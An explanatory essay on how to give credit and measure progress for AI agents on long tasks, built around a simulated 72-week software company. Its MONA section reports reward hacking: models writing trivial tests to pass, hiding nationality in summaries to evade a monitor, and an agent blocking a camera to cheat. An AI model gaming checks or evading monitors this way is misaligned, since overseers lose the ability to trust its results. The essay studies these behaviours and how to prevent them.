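| Reward shaping | A formula that scores any situation | The score afterwards minus the score before | A poor formula gives little help |
| Learned credit | Finished runs | The predicted cash afterwards minus the prediction before | The prediction model needs many outcomes |
| Judged steps | A person or model to rate decisions | The rating | The judge may be wrong, or easy to fool |

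### Bonuses that cancel out

Suppose the owner believes free trials lead to sales and adds a bonus to the agent's reward each time it opens a trial programme. The agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by closing the programme and reopening it. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote a case from 1998 in which two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the start.

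Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The developer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential. The bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor (1 means no discounting). Opening a trial programme now earns a bonus, and closing it costs the same amount.

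In a three-step version of the company example, with γ = 1, the potential is zero at the start, $200,000 while a trial programme is running, $500,000 once a customer has signed a contract, and zero again when the run ends. The "seller" opens a trial programme, signs a contract and serves the customer. The "toggler" opens the programme, closes it and opens it again.

| Plan and type of bonus | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final cash | Total reward |
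| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller, $200,000 per opening | +$200,000 | 0 | 0 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Toggler, $200,000 per opening | +$200,000 | 0 | +$200,000 | $150,000 | $550,000 |
| Seller, potential-based | +$200,000 | +$300,000 | −$500,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Toggler, potential-based | +$200,000 | −$200,000 | 0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The simple bonus makes the toggler look better, although it earns half as much cash. The potential-based bonuses cancel out, because the sum over the run is

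(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every plan starts in the same situation and ends with a potential of zero, so this sum is the same for all plans and can't change which one is best. If the potential didn't return to zero at the end, the seller would keep $500,000 for the contract on top of the cash it brought in.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except rescaling them all, can make an inferior plan look best in some task, unless the developer knows more about the task.

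The cancellation also limits how much shaping can help. The basic policy gradient rule uses only the total reward of the run, which shaping changes by the same amount for every plan, so the agent learns nothing from shaping. Shaping does help algorithms that credit a decision mainly with the rewards that follow soon after it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several such algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's first estimates of how good each situation is. Because the potentials are the developer's guesses, shaping can save many runs if they are good, but the agent may need many runs to unlearn them if they are bad.

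The best potential for each situation is the outcome an ideal agent would expect from it. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues approximated this by counting subgoals. For a company with five milestones in 72 weeks, their formula would give a potential of −36 after the second milestone, meaning about 36 weeks of work remain. This works well if the milestones lead to the goal, but a founder often doesn't know which ones do.

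### Predicting the final cash

If nobody can write down a good potential, a developer can train a model to estimate one. This model, called a *value function*, predicts the final outcome from the present situation. If the predicted final cash is $1 million before the price rise in week 10 and $800,000 after it, the price rise gets a reward of −$200,000 straight away.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, used such predictions to divide a late reward among the steps that led to it. They trained a neural network with a memory to predict the final result at every step of a run. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction, and a correction at the end makes the rewards add up to the real result. This is how the method might divide $1.4 million of final cash, if the prediction stays the same in all the other weeks:

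| Point in the run | Predicted final cash | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1 | $1.00 million | +$1.00 million |
| Week 10: price rise | $0.80 million | −$0.20 million |
| Week 12: support team hired | $1.10 million | +$0.30 million |
| Week 40: rival collapses | $1.35 million | +$0.25 million |
| Week 72: actual cash | $1.40 million | +$0.05 million |

Whatever the agent did in week 40 gets credit for the rival's collapse, but this kind of luck averages out over many runs. Some prediction errors also cancel. If the network's predictions are $300,000 too high both before and after the price rise, their difference is still correct.

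Shaping leaves the original reward at the end of the run, whereas RUDDER moves it to earlier steps. In artificial tasks, RUDDER's advantage over standard methods seemed to grow exponentially with the reward's delay. In one of these tasks, an agent could defuse a bomb for a large reward at the end or run away for small immediate rewards.

The results on real games were less impressive. RUDDER reached a higher final score than the standard method in 29 of 52 Atari games and a lower one in 23. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. The gains were larger in four games that the researchers had picked for their delayed rewards, such as *Bowling*, so the method probably helps when rewards are delayed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble with very long runs and can produce spurious rewards.

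Later methods divide the reward differently. One gives every step an equal share, according to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023).

### The prediction model needs outcomes too

In the earlier example with 72 independent decisions, a perfect prediction model would remove the random variation from the other weeks and cut the runs needed per price from about 4,500 to about 63. But the model needs finished runs to train on, and RUDDER's network learned only from completed games. Each Atari agent practised for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of non-stop play.

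An owner with ten finished companies has 720 weekly records but only ten final cash figures to train on. A linear regression on nine columns of random numbers would fit all ten figures exactly but be useless for predicting the eleventh company's. A value function also depends on the policy that produced its training runs. If the agent later learns to keep its customers, a model trained on companies that lost customers will predict too little final cash after every price rise.

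Learned credit therefore makes better use of outcomes the developer already has. RUDDER stores runs with surprising results and trains on them more often, which helps when informative runs are rare. Successful runs by people can also serve as examples. The developer still needs the first few hundred outcomes, even with these methods.

### Credit for each turn of a language model

In the last two years, researchers have built many versions of this idea for language-model agents. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes MT-GRPO, which rewards individual turns. A turn is one complete response, usually with a tool call and its result. Its reward combines a score for the turn itself, such as the quality of a search, with a share of the reward for the final result. The rewards for later turns depend mostly on the final result. *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit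 at each tool call, because that is where the agent gets new information.

*VETTA* (2026) trains one small model to estimate the value of both whole turns and single tokens, so that a bad choice within a good response can get less credit than the rest. Meta's SWEET-RL uses what Zhang calls a privileged critic, a value model that has access during training to information hidden from the agent. For the company, such a critic could have access to each simulated customer's satisfaction.

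GiGPO finds situations that several runs have in common and compares what happened next, without training a value model. Suppose eight agents reach the same page of a web shop, where five click on the first product and three refine their search. If the three succeed more often, refining the search gets more credit. Feng and colleagues introduced GiGPO in 2025 and reported success rates more than 12 percentage points higher than GRPO's on household tasks and more than 9 points higher on web shopping. SWEET-RL reports a gain of 6 points over other methods on tasks where an agent works with a simulated person.

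These are large gains, but web shopping and household tasks take only 5 to 20 turns, and developers can restart them as often as they like. Two companies almost never reach the same situation, so GiGPO would have almost nothing to compare. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) deals with this by giving more weight to similar situations instead of requiring identical ones, though someone would still have to decide what counts as similar for a company. The paper mainly tests the method on small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

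Researchers also rarely check whether these methods credit the right turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that researchers still evaluate them mostly by final success.

### Judging the steps of a solution

In *process supervision*, a judge rewards the quality of individual steps, so an agent can learn before there are any outcomes. Much of the early evidence comes from mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with rewarding only the final answer. Both produced correct answers at similar rates, and final-answer feedback needed fewer labels. But getting the reasoning right required step-level feedback or a model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct answers, the best system reduced reasoning errors from the previous best of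 14.0% to 3.4%.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. Their rule doesn't really cover final cash, which is a fairly reliable measure but arrives too rarely.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to maths problems. They used these labels to train a model that picks the best of many solutions. It picked a correct one for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a model trained on final answers. This result concerns choosing among finished solutions. Rewarding an agent with the same model is riskier because the agent can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

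In their 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek's researchers gave this as one reason for not using process rewards. They also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning or tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Models didn't label steps well enough, and people couldn't label enough of them by hand. R1 instead learned mainly from automatic checks of final answers. The company's steps are easy to define because they are weekly decisions, but its owner has no simple way to check the final result.

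Developers increasingly have a language model judge each turn against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Zhang's survey describes this as a way to score turns whose quality is subjective or hard to verify, such as planning. A rubric for the company might award one point for checking cancellations before raising prices and another for estimating the effect on cash. The agent would learn to do both, whether or not doing so led to better prices.

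### MONA: approval instead of results

In ordinary reinforcement learning, judging every step doesn't stop an agent from preparing an exploit over several steps. For example, it might change the definition of "active customer" in the company's reports in week 10 to include anyone who opens an email, then buy a mailing list in week 30, sharply increasing the reported number of active customers. Researchers call this multi-step reward hacking, which means taking several steps to earn a high reward in a way the designer would not want.

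Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove the incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses each action to maximise

reward = immediate result + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Nothing that happens in later steps affects this reward. The redefinition in week 10 would have to look like a good idea in week 10, because the agent would get no credit in that week for the inflated numbers of week 30.

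The researchers designed MONA for safety, but it also removes most of the wait for feedback, because an overseer can approve a price rise on the day the agent proposes it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same rewards for both methods:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model rated the tests for correctness, using a rubric, but the instructions did not mention coverage. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested the same already sorted list ten times and then returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
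- **Judging loan applications.** The model summarised an application and then decided from its own summary. The correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
- **Pushing a box past a camera.** A simple agent on a four-by-four grid had to push one box into a hole, but could earn a double reward by blocking a camera first. In results from the released data, which Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

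The first two tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three so that cheating would be rewarded. The results show that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat, but they provide little evidence of how it would work over 72 decisions in a real market.

MONA also reduces performance somewhat, because an agent trained this way won't learn an excellent strategy if its overseer can't recognise it as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in one of the Go program AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can usually still detect and correct reward hacking. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a misleading memo that wins approval for a bad price.

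### Good strategies and plausible ones

In the camera task, the overseer's approval was based on a perfect solution that a computer had calculated in advance. No such solution exists for the company, and a judge who has seen few companies succeed or fail may be unable to tell a good strategy from one that merely sounds good. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise, which include rapid feedback, apply to judges as well as managers, and a judge of 72-week plans has had little such feedback.

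Filan (2025) raised a related objection, which he credits to Richard Ngo, in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. An overseer decides whether to approve an action by imagining where it will lead. If the overseer imagines wrongly, MONA rewards the agent for a bad long-term plan, and an agent could learn to propose whatever makes the overseer imagine a good future.

Lindner had argued earlier in the interview that a hack would have to look at least as good to the overseer as a plan the overseer understands. The preparations for a hack usually look odd, so a judge can mark them down without knowing what they are for. This is a good answer about cheating, but it doesn't help much with honest mistakes, because a mistake like cutting the support team to save money doesn't look odd.

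A better reply to the objection that judges make honest mistakes is that a judge only has to be more accurate than the final result, which is a very weak guide to any single decision. In the example with 72 independent decisions, trying each price in one run identifies the better price 51.7% of the time. A judge who is right 60% of the time is as accurate as trying each price in 37 runs. An owner running ten companies at once would need about ten years to complete those runs.

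Averaging over more runs reduces errors due to chance, but asking the same judge again doesn't correct its mistaken beliefs. After thousands of runs, the better price will almost certainly have the higher average result. If the judge wrongly believes that low prices always win the market, it will give the same answer a thousand times, and the agent will learn to charge too little. Several judges would help only if they didn't share the belief. A judge is therefore most useful for routine decisions, where its mistakes vary from case to case, and least useful for an unusual strategy that the whole industry misunderstands.

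Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can do at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the result the expert would get by taking over after it. The proof assumes that the overseer knows this result, but someone who has run one company can only guess it.

The early evidence on imperfect judges is mixed. In the original camera task, an agent with very noisy approval could still do well if allowed to plan several steps ahead. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained model and saw no cheating in the best run, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The small pilot used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and has not been peer reviewed. Heath attributes the low rate to the short training. The absence of cheating isn't very reassuring, since an agent that mostly fails at a task has also had little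 chance to learn to cheat.

Improving a judge by showing it how the agent's decisions turned out can bring back the hacking that MONA prevents. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary again, because doing so improved the copy's decisions. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on its real consequences. A judge could still learn from companies other people have run, because the agent had no influence on those results.

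## Using past records and shorter tasks in place of full trials

Companies run by other people leave behind accounts, price lists and emails. An owner can use these records to train a judge and to estimate how a new agent would have done in the same position. Shorter tasks also avoid the 72-week wait, since an agent can attempt hundreds of them in a day. Both methods give the owner plenty of results, but the results come from other people's decisions or from much smaller jobs.

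### Reweighting old runs

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of an old policy's decisions to estimate how well a new policy would do. The standard method, importance weighting, gives a recorded run more weight if the new policy is more likely than the old one to make the same choices.

This works well with a single decision. Suppose human managers raised the price in 20% of the recorded companies, and the agent would raise it 60% of the time. Each company that raised the price then counts three times (0.6 ÷ 0.2), and each company that didn't counts as half (0.4 ÷ 0.8). If companies that raised the price ended with $1.5 million on average and the rest with $1 million, the managers averaged $1.1 million and the estimate for the agent is $1.3 million.

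For a run of 72 decisions, the weight is a product of 72 such ratios:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) ÷ μ(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a₇₂ | s₇₂) ÷ μ(a₇₂ | s₇₂)]

Here π is the new policy and μ the old one. Averaging w × final cash over the recorded runs gives an estimate that is correct on average but can be extremely noisy. Because w is the product of the individual ratios, its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem.

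As a rule of thumb, n weighted runs carry about as much information as n ÷ (average of w²) runs of the new policy itself, where w is a run's weight. Suppose the old managers chose between two options each week by tossing a coin, and the agent picks one of them 66% of the time. Each week's ratio is then 1.32 or 0.68, and its square averages about 1.1. Over 72 independent weeks, w² averages 1.1⁷², or about 955, so a thousand recorded runs carry about as much information as one run of the new policy.

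| Agent's choice between the two options | Average squared ratio | Value of 1,000 records of 12 weeks | Value of 1,000 records of 72 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% and 45% | 1.01 | 887 runs | 489 runs |
| 66% and 34% | 1.10 | 319 runs | 1 run |
| 72% and 28% | 1.20 | 112 runs | 0.002 runs |

In the middle row, a typical 72-week run gets a weight of about 0.02. A run in which the coin landed on the agent's favourite option every week would get about 480 million. The estimate therefore depends on a few very unusual runs, and the records probably contain none of them.

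Old records are useful for evaluating agents that differ only slightly from the old managers, or for evaluating one decision at a time. With only one decision in the pricing example, the squared ratio averages 2, so a thousand records are still equivalent to 500 runs.

Even short runs have other difficulties. If no manager ever tried usage pricing, the ratio's denominator is zero, and no weighting can show what usage pricing would earn. Managers also don't record the probability of each choice, so someone has to estimate it. A language model does calculate a probability for every token, but a single weekly decision may contain thousands of tokens. And if managers cut prices after hearing that a rival was about to launch, but the records don't mention the rival, the method will attribute the damage from the launch to the price cuts.

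### Weighting situations instead of runs

Liu and colleagues avoid the long product by giving a weight to each recorded step instead of each run. The weight has two factors, however long the run is:

(time the new policy spends in situation s ÷ time the old policy spends there) × [π(a | s) ÷ μ(a | s)]

They illustrate the idea with an agent walking around a ring of squares. The old policy usually steps clockwise, and the new one steps anticlockwise just as often. After 72 steps the two paths look completely different, and the products of ratios vary enormously. But both policies spend the same amount of time on every square, so the first factor is always 1 and only the ratio for the current step remains.

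There are no records of the new policy in use, so the developer has to estimate how much time it would spend in each situation. Liu and colleagues use a balance condition, which requires that, over the long run, the weighted number of arrivals in a situation match the weight of that situation. Their algorithm adjusts the weights until the records satisfy this condition, using a second function to find situations where it fails.

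Removing the product requires stronger assumptions. The description of a situation must include everything that affects what happens next. The old policy must have visited every situation the new one would reach. Either the process must settle into a steady pattern or the developer must discount later rewards.

The company's final cash equals its starting cash plus 72 weekly changes, all recorded in the accounts, so the late score isn't an obstacle. The assumptions are harder to meet. Customers' goodwill affects future sales but isn't in the accounts. A company that either grows or goes bankrupt doesn't settle into a steady pattern. And if no recorded company had more than 5,000 customers, the records contain nothing about managing 50,000.

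A version for runs of fixed length uses separate weights for each week. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) showed that this isn't always an improvement, even with the exact weights. In one of the paper's two-step examples, this version's estimates had a variance of 0.32, compared with 0.23 for the plain product. It helps in long runs, where under certain conditions its variance grows with the square of the horizon instead of exponentially. It is therefore probably the better method for 72 weeks, but an owner with records of a few dozen companies is unlikely to estimate the weights accurately.

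### Backtests

A *backtest* gives an agent only the information available on some past date, then compares its forecasts or strategy with what happened next. An agent could forecast the 2024 sales of a thousand companies in an afternoon, and its owner could score them the same day.

However, the outcomes of past events may already be in the agent's training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that developers' stated knowledge cutoffs are unreliable. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. After the researchers changed its instructions to state that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. They acknowledge that the model could have guessed, since people were already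 discussing a possible visit in October.

The safest remedy is to use only events that happened after the model's release, but for long plans this brings back much of the delay. A clean backtest of a 72-week plan needs a model that is at least 72 weeks old, and by then about ten newer models will have succeeded it as the best available. Still, the backtest produces a thousand results after that wait, where a full trial would produce one.

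Search engines can leak outcomes too. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020, and the top results were about US politics, although the attack on the Capitol happened in 2021. A search for "wuhan" before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute. Some pages had wrong dates or later updates. Other pages were old, but the search engine ranked them using what became important afterwards. A fixed archive of dated news and a simple keyword search would avoid most of this, though the agent would probably find less useful material.

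Company accounts have the same problem. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer contain the original figures. An agent that appears to predict Enron's trouble from those databases is using numbers that no investor had at the time.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A 2025 backtest could include this question only if the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had settled early in this way, so they needed no forecasting. In another set, at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons.

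Questions that researchers write from news reports after the events can be even easier. In one such set, weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. Paleka and colleagues judged that more than 90% of its questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a bin on a particular block in Detroit. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

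The most serious selection problem in business backtests is survivorship. If a company closes in early 2025, reporters stop writing about it, and nobody later writes a question about its revenue that autumn, to which the right answer would have been zero. A test built from companies still in the news would therefore favour an agent that never predicts bankruptcy, even though bankruptcy is one of the main things an owner wants to know about.

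A thousand questions about one period can also depend on very few events. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next US presidential election is a coin toss. If the forecaster picks a winner and answers every question about 2025 politics to match, they have a 50% chance of an excellent score. A forecaster who gives honest probabilities will usually score worse than one who gambled and won. This is the single-seed problem again, because the forecasts can be scored against only one course of events.

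Backtests of trading strategies need further precautions. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in financial trading, recommends walk-forward tests, in which researchers develop a strategy on data from one period, test it on the next, then move both periods forward and repeat. It also calls for realistic trading costs, tests in different market conditions, and limits on how much money a strategy can handle. Many studies report only prediction accuracy, but trading on an accurate prediction can still lose money after costs.

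A small investor hardly affects the price of a share, so past prices give a fair estimate of what a trade would have earned. But when the software company raises its price, its customers respond, and past records can't show how they would have responded to a price rise that never happened. A backtest can therefore show whether an agent forecasts a market well, but the owner needs a simulator or a real trial to find out whether it would run a company well in that market.

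### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Some forecasts will never have a result to check against. In week 10, the owner may want to know how much free trials would add to final cash. Even in week 72, the accounts will show the company either with free trials or without them, so the owner can't calculate the difference from them.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed paying forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers. The organisers divide people with strong track records into two separate groups. Each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median answer. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and report its best estimate, the best way to match it is to do the same.

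Forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer, which weakens this argument. Karger and colleagues describe three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. All three get the prize if they say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. The researchers show that if one of them always does serious work and the others know it, only the 500 million answer remains stable. This assumes that careful people reach the same answer and that the prize is worth the effort.

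Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information they think the other group lacks. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Friends in opposite groups could agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers have to keep the membership secret.

In the first experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast things like COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for prizes for matching the real results, and another for matching a panel of superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments). In the control group, prizes depended only on luck. On the main measure, the two groups with prizes for accuracy did equally well, and both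 beat the control group. On a second measure, which included how well people judged their own uncertainty, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the group matching the real results.

This is good evidence that the method gets people to make an effort, but much weaker evidence for questions whose answers can't be checked, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes for accuracy on the real results. Nobody on either side would have that incentive in a forecast about the next century. Twenty-six days is also much shorter than 72 weeks.

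The second study was closer to the intended use. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then assuming the government immediately introduced a particular policy. The difference between the estimates is the policy's forecast effect. The word "immediately" matters because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. If the organisers simply asked how many people would die in a year with a mask mandate, forecasters might give a high number for that reason. Likewise, companies often cut prices when they are in trouble, so the owner should ask about a price cut this week with everything else unchanged.

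Reciprocal scoring cannot correct a belief that both groups share. If every forecaster wrongly thinks that free trials are always profitable, they will agree with each other and still win their prizes. The method draws out what skilled people already know, which may be valuable, but it adds no new outcomes. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using such methods alongside ordinary accuracy scores, and acknowledge that the gains in information may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

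### How METR measures task length

Researchers can also give an agent shorter tasks and measure how its success rate changes with task length. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the model takes.

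To find it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), these people knew the field but not the particular project. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

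probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is exactly one half.

METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January from 170 tasks to 228, but few of them are long. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and five of those would take 16 hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

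METR has a similar problem to the owner's. Timing one person on a 16-hour task takes two working days, and a reliable figure requires timing several people. A task as long as the company's run would take each of them 72 weeks. Long tasks therefore have the least reliable times, although they matter most for measuring the best models.

These estimates are very uncertain. On the newer set, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. They also depend on the choice of tasks. After the January changes, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

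A further difficulty arose in June 2026, when METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated attempts to cheat, such as exploiting faults in the test environment instead of solving the task. In September, METR (2026) relied on only five tasks over ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, including one about speeding up the training of a small language model and one about judging conceptual arguments.

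In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

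Data from inside AI companies suggest a bigger gap between test tasks and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 to conclude that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would give roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

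Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. An employee who knows the project may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers, who start without that knowledge. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests, so the 16 minutes depends partly on his adjustment. But real requests are often unclear, and an agent running a company would get many like that.

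### From half the time to four times in five

An owner would hardly hand over a company to an agent that succeeds half the time. Toby Ord has proposed a simple model for converting the 50% horizon into horizons at higher success rates. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying. Then

probability of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

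and the 80% horizon is log₂(1 ÷ 0.8), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is only about one-seventieth of it.

Claude Opus 4.5's results don't fit Ord's model. Its 50% horizon on METR's older task set was 289 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes. For tasks of that length, Ord's model predicts a 6% failure rate, while METR's curve gives 20%.

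Some of this gap could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. But a ratio of 0.32 would need a 50% horizon of 84 minutes, which is below that range. The different shapes of the two curves don't explain the gap either, because if tasks followed Ord's model exactly, METR's type of curve would still give a ratio of about a third.

Tasks of the same length probably differ in how hard they are for an AI. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 2,000 minutes on the other half. Each half follows Ord's model exactly, but together they give a 50% horizon of 134 minutes and an 80% horizon of 22 minutes, a ratio of 0.16. The agent fails many short tasks because they are of a type it finds hard, and it succeeds at some very long tasks of the other type.

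The ratio makes a big difference to long plans. Seventy-two weeks of full-time work is about 2,900 hours. To have an 80% chance of completing a job of that length, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 9,000 hours under Ord's model. With the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5, it would need about 31,000 hours, which is more than 15 years of work. Nobody knows whether either curve holds so far beyond the data, so these figures mainly show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to dependable performance.

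### Carrying out more steps

Short tasks are most likely to help with long plans if long plans fail through small slips. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. If a single slip ruins a run, an improvement that looks trivial on a short test can therefore let an agent complete runs ten times as long.

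In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues separated execution from planning by giving models both the plan and all the facts they needed. At each turn, the model had to look up the numbers for certain words in a dictionary it was given and add them to a running total. Larger models did this correctly for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

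Accuracy per step also fell as the run went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering largely did. An error in the notes from week 5 could therefore make the company's agent more likely to make new mistakes in later weeks.

Researchers can also use short problems to train models to solve longer ones. In *h1*, Motwani and colleagues (2025) chained primary-school maths problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. They rewarded the model only for the final answer and made the chains longer as it improved. The trained models also did better on competition problems that had not been made by chaining.

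Lengthening the chains gradually deals with the shortage of successes described earlier. If a model solves each problem half the time, it completes a chain of ten about once in a thousand attempts, so it almost never gets a reward. It completes a chain of two a quarter of the time, so it gets enough rewards to learn from. Once it solves each problem 90% of the time, it completes a chain of ten in 35% of attempts, and the longer chain becomes useful for training.

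The short tasks must still be hard enough that the model sometimes fails. As Ord points out in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a model that almost always passes learns little from each result, which is a problem for anyone trying to raise its reliability from 99% to 99.9%.

Ord also doubts that the gains from reinforcement learning on selected tasks transfer far beyond them. When DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. Language models start with much broader knowledge, and results from chained maths problems and Surge AI's simulated support desk show some transfer. But those tests were mostly on work with a similar structure and results that a computer can check.

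### Choosing what to do

Running a company also involves deciding which steps to take, and accurate execution doesn't make up for a bad plan. An agent could look up every figure correctly and send every invoice on time for 72 weeks, and still go bankrupt because it chose customers who would never pay enough.

The available tests differ in how much of this choice they leave to the agent:

| Test | What the agent has to choose | How researchers check success |
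| --- | --- | --- |
| Running total | Nothing, since it has the plan | Correct total |
| Chained maths problems | How to solve each problem | Correct final answer |
| METR's software tasks | How to reach a set goal | Mostly automatic scoring |
| Simulated company | Which customers, prices and products to pursue | Final cash |

Models appear to be weaker at open-ended choices than at execution. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are research tasks, not business decisions, and METR's staff may have high standards for tests. But an agent choosing a company's strategy faces a similar difficulty, since no automatic check can identify a good idea when it is proposed.

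Chen and colleagues shortened the run of their simulated software company from 500 days to 50 to test whether length was the main problem. They told the agents to maximise cash over the shorter period. No evaluated model finished with more cash than it started with, and the researchers conclude that most current models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal.

That conclusion is plausible, but the starting balance is a hard target for a company with only 50 days to earn back its costs. The rule-based program that ended the full simulation with $15.8 million commits about $333,000 to product development and advertising in its first 50 days, so it could easily be below $1 million at that point too. But an agent trying only to maximize its cash on day 50 could keep most of its money by spending very little, so a large loss would still suggest poor choices. Comparing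 each model with both the rule-based program and a company that does almost nothing would show how much of the loss was avoidable.

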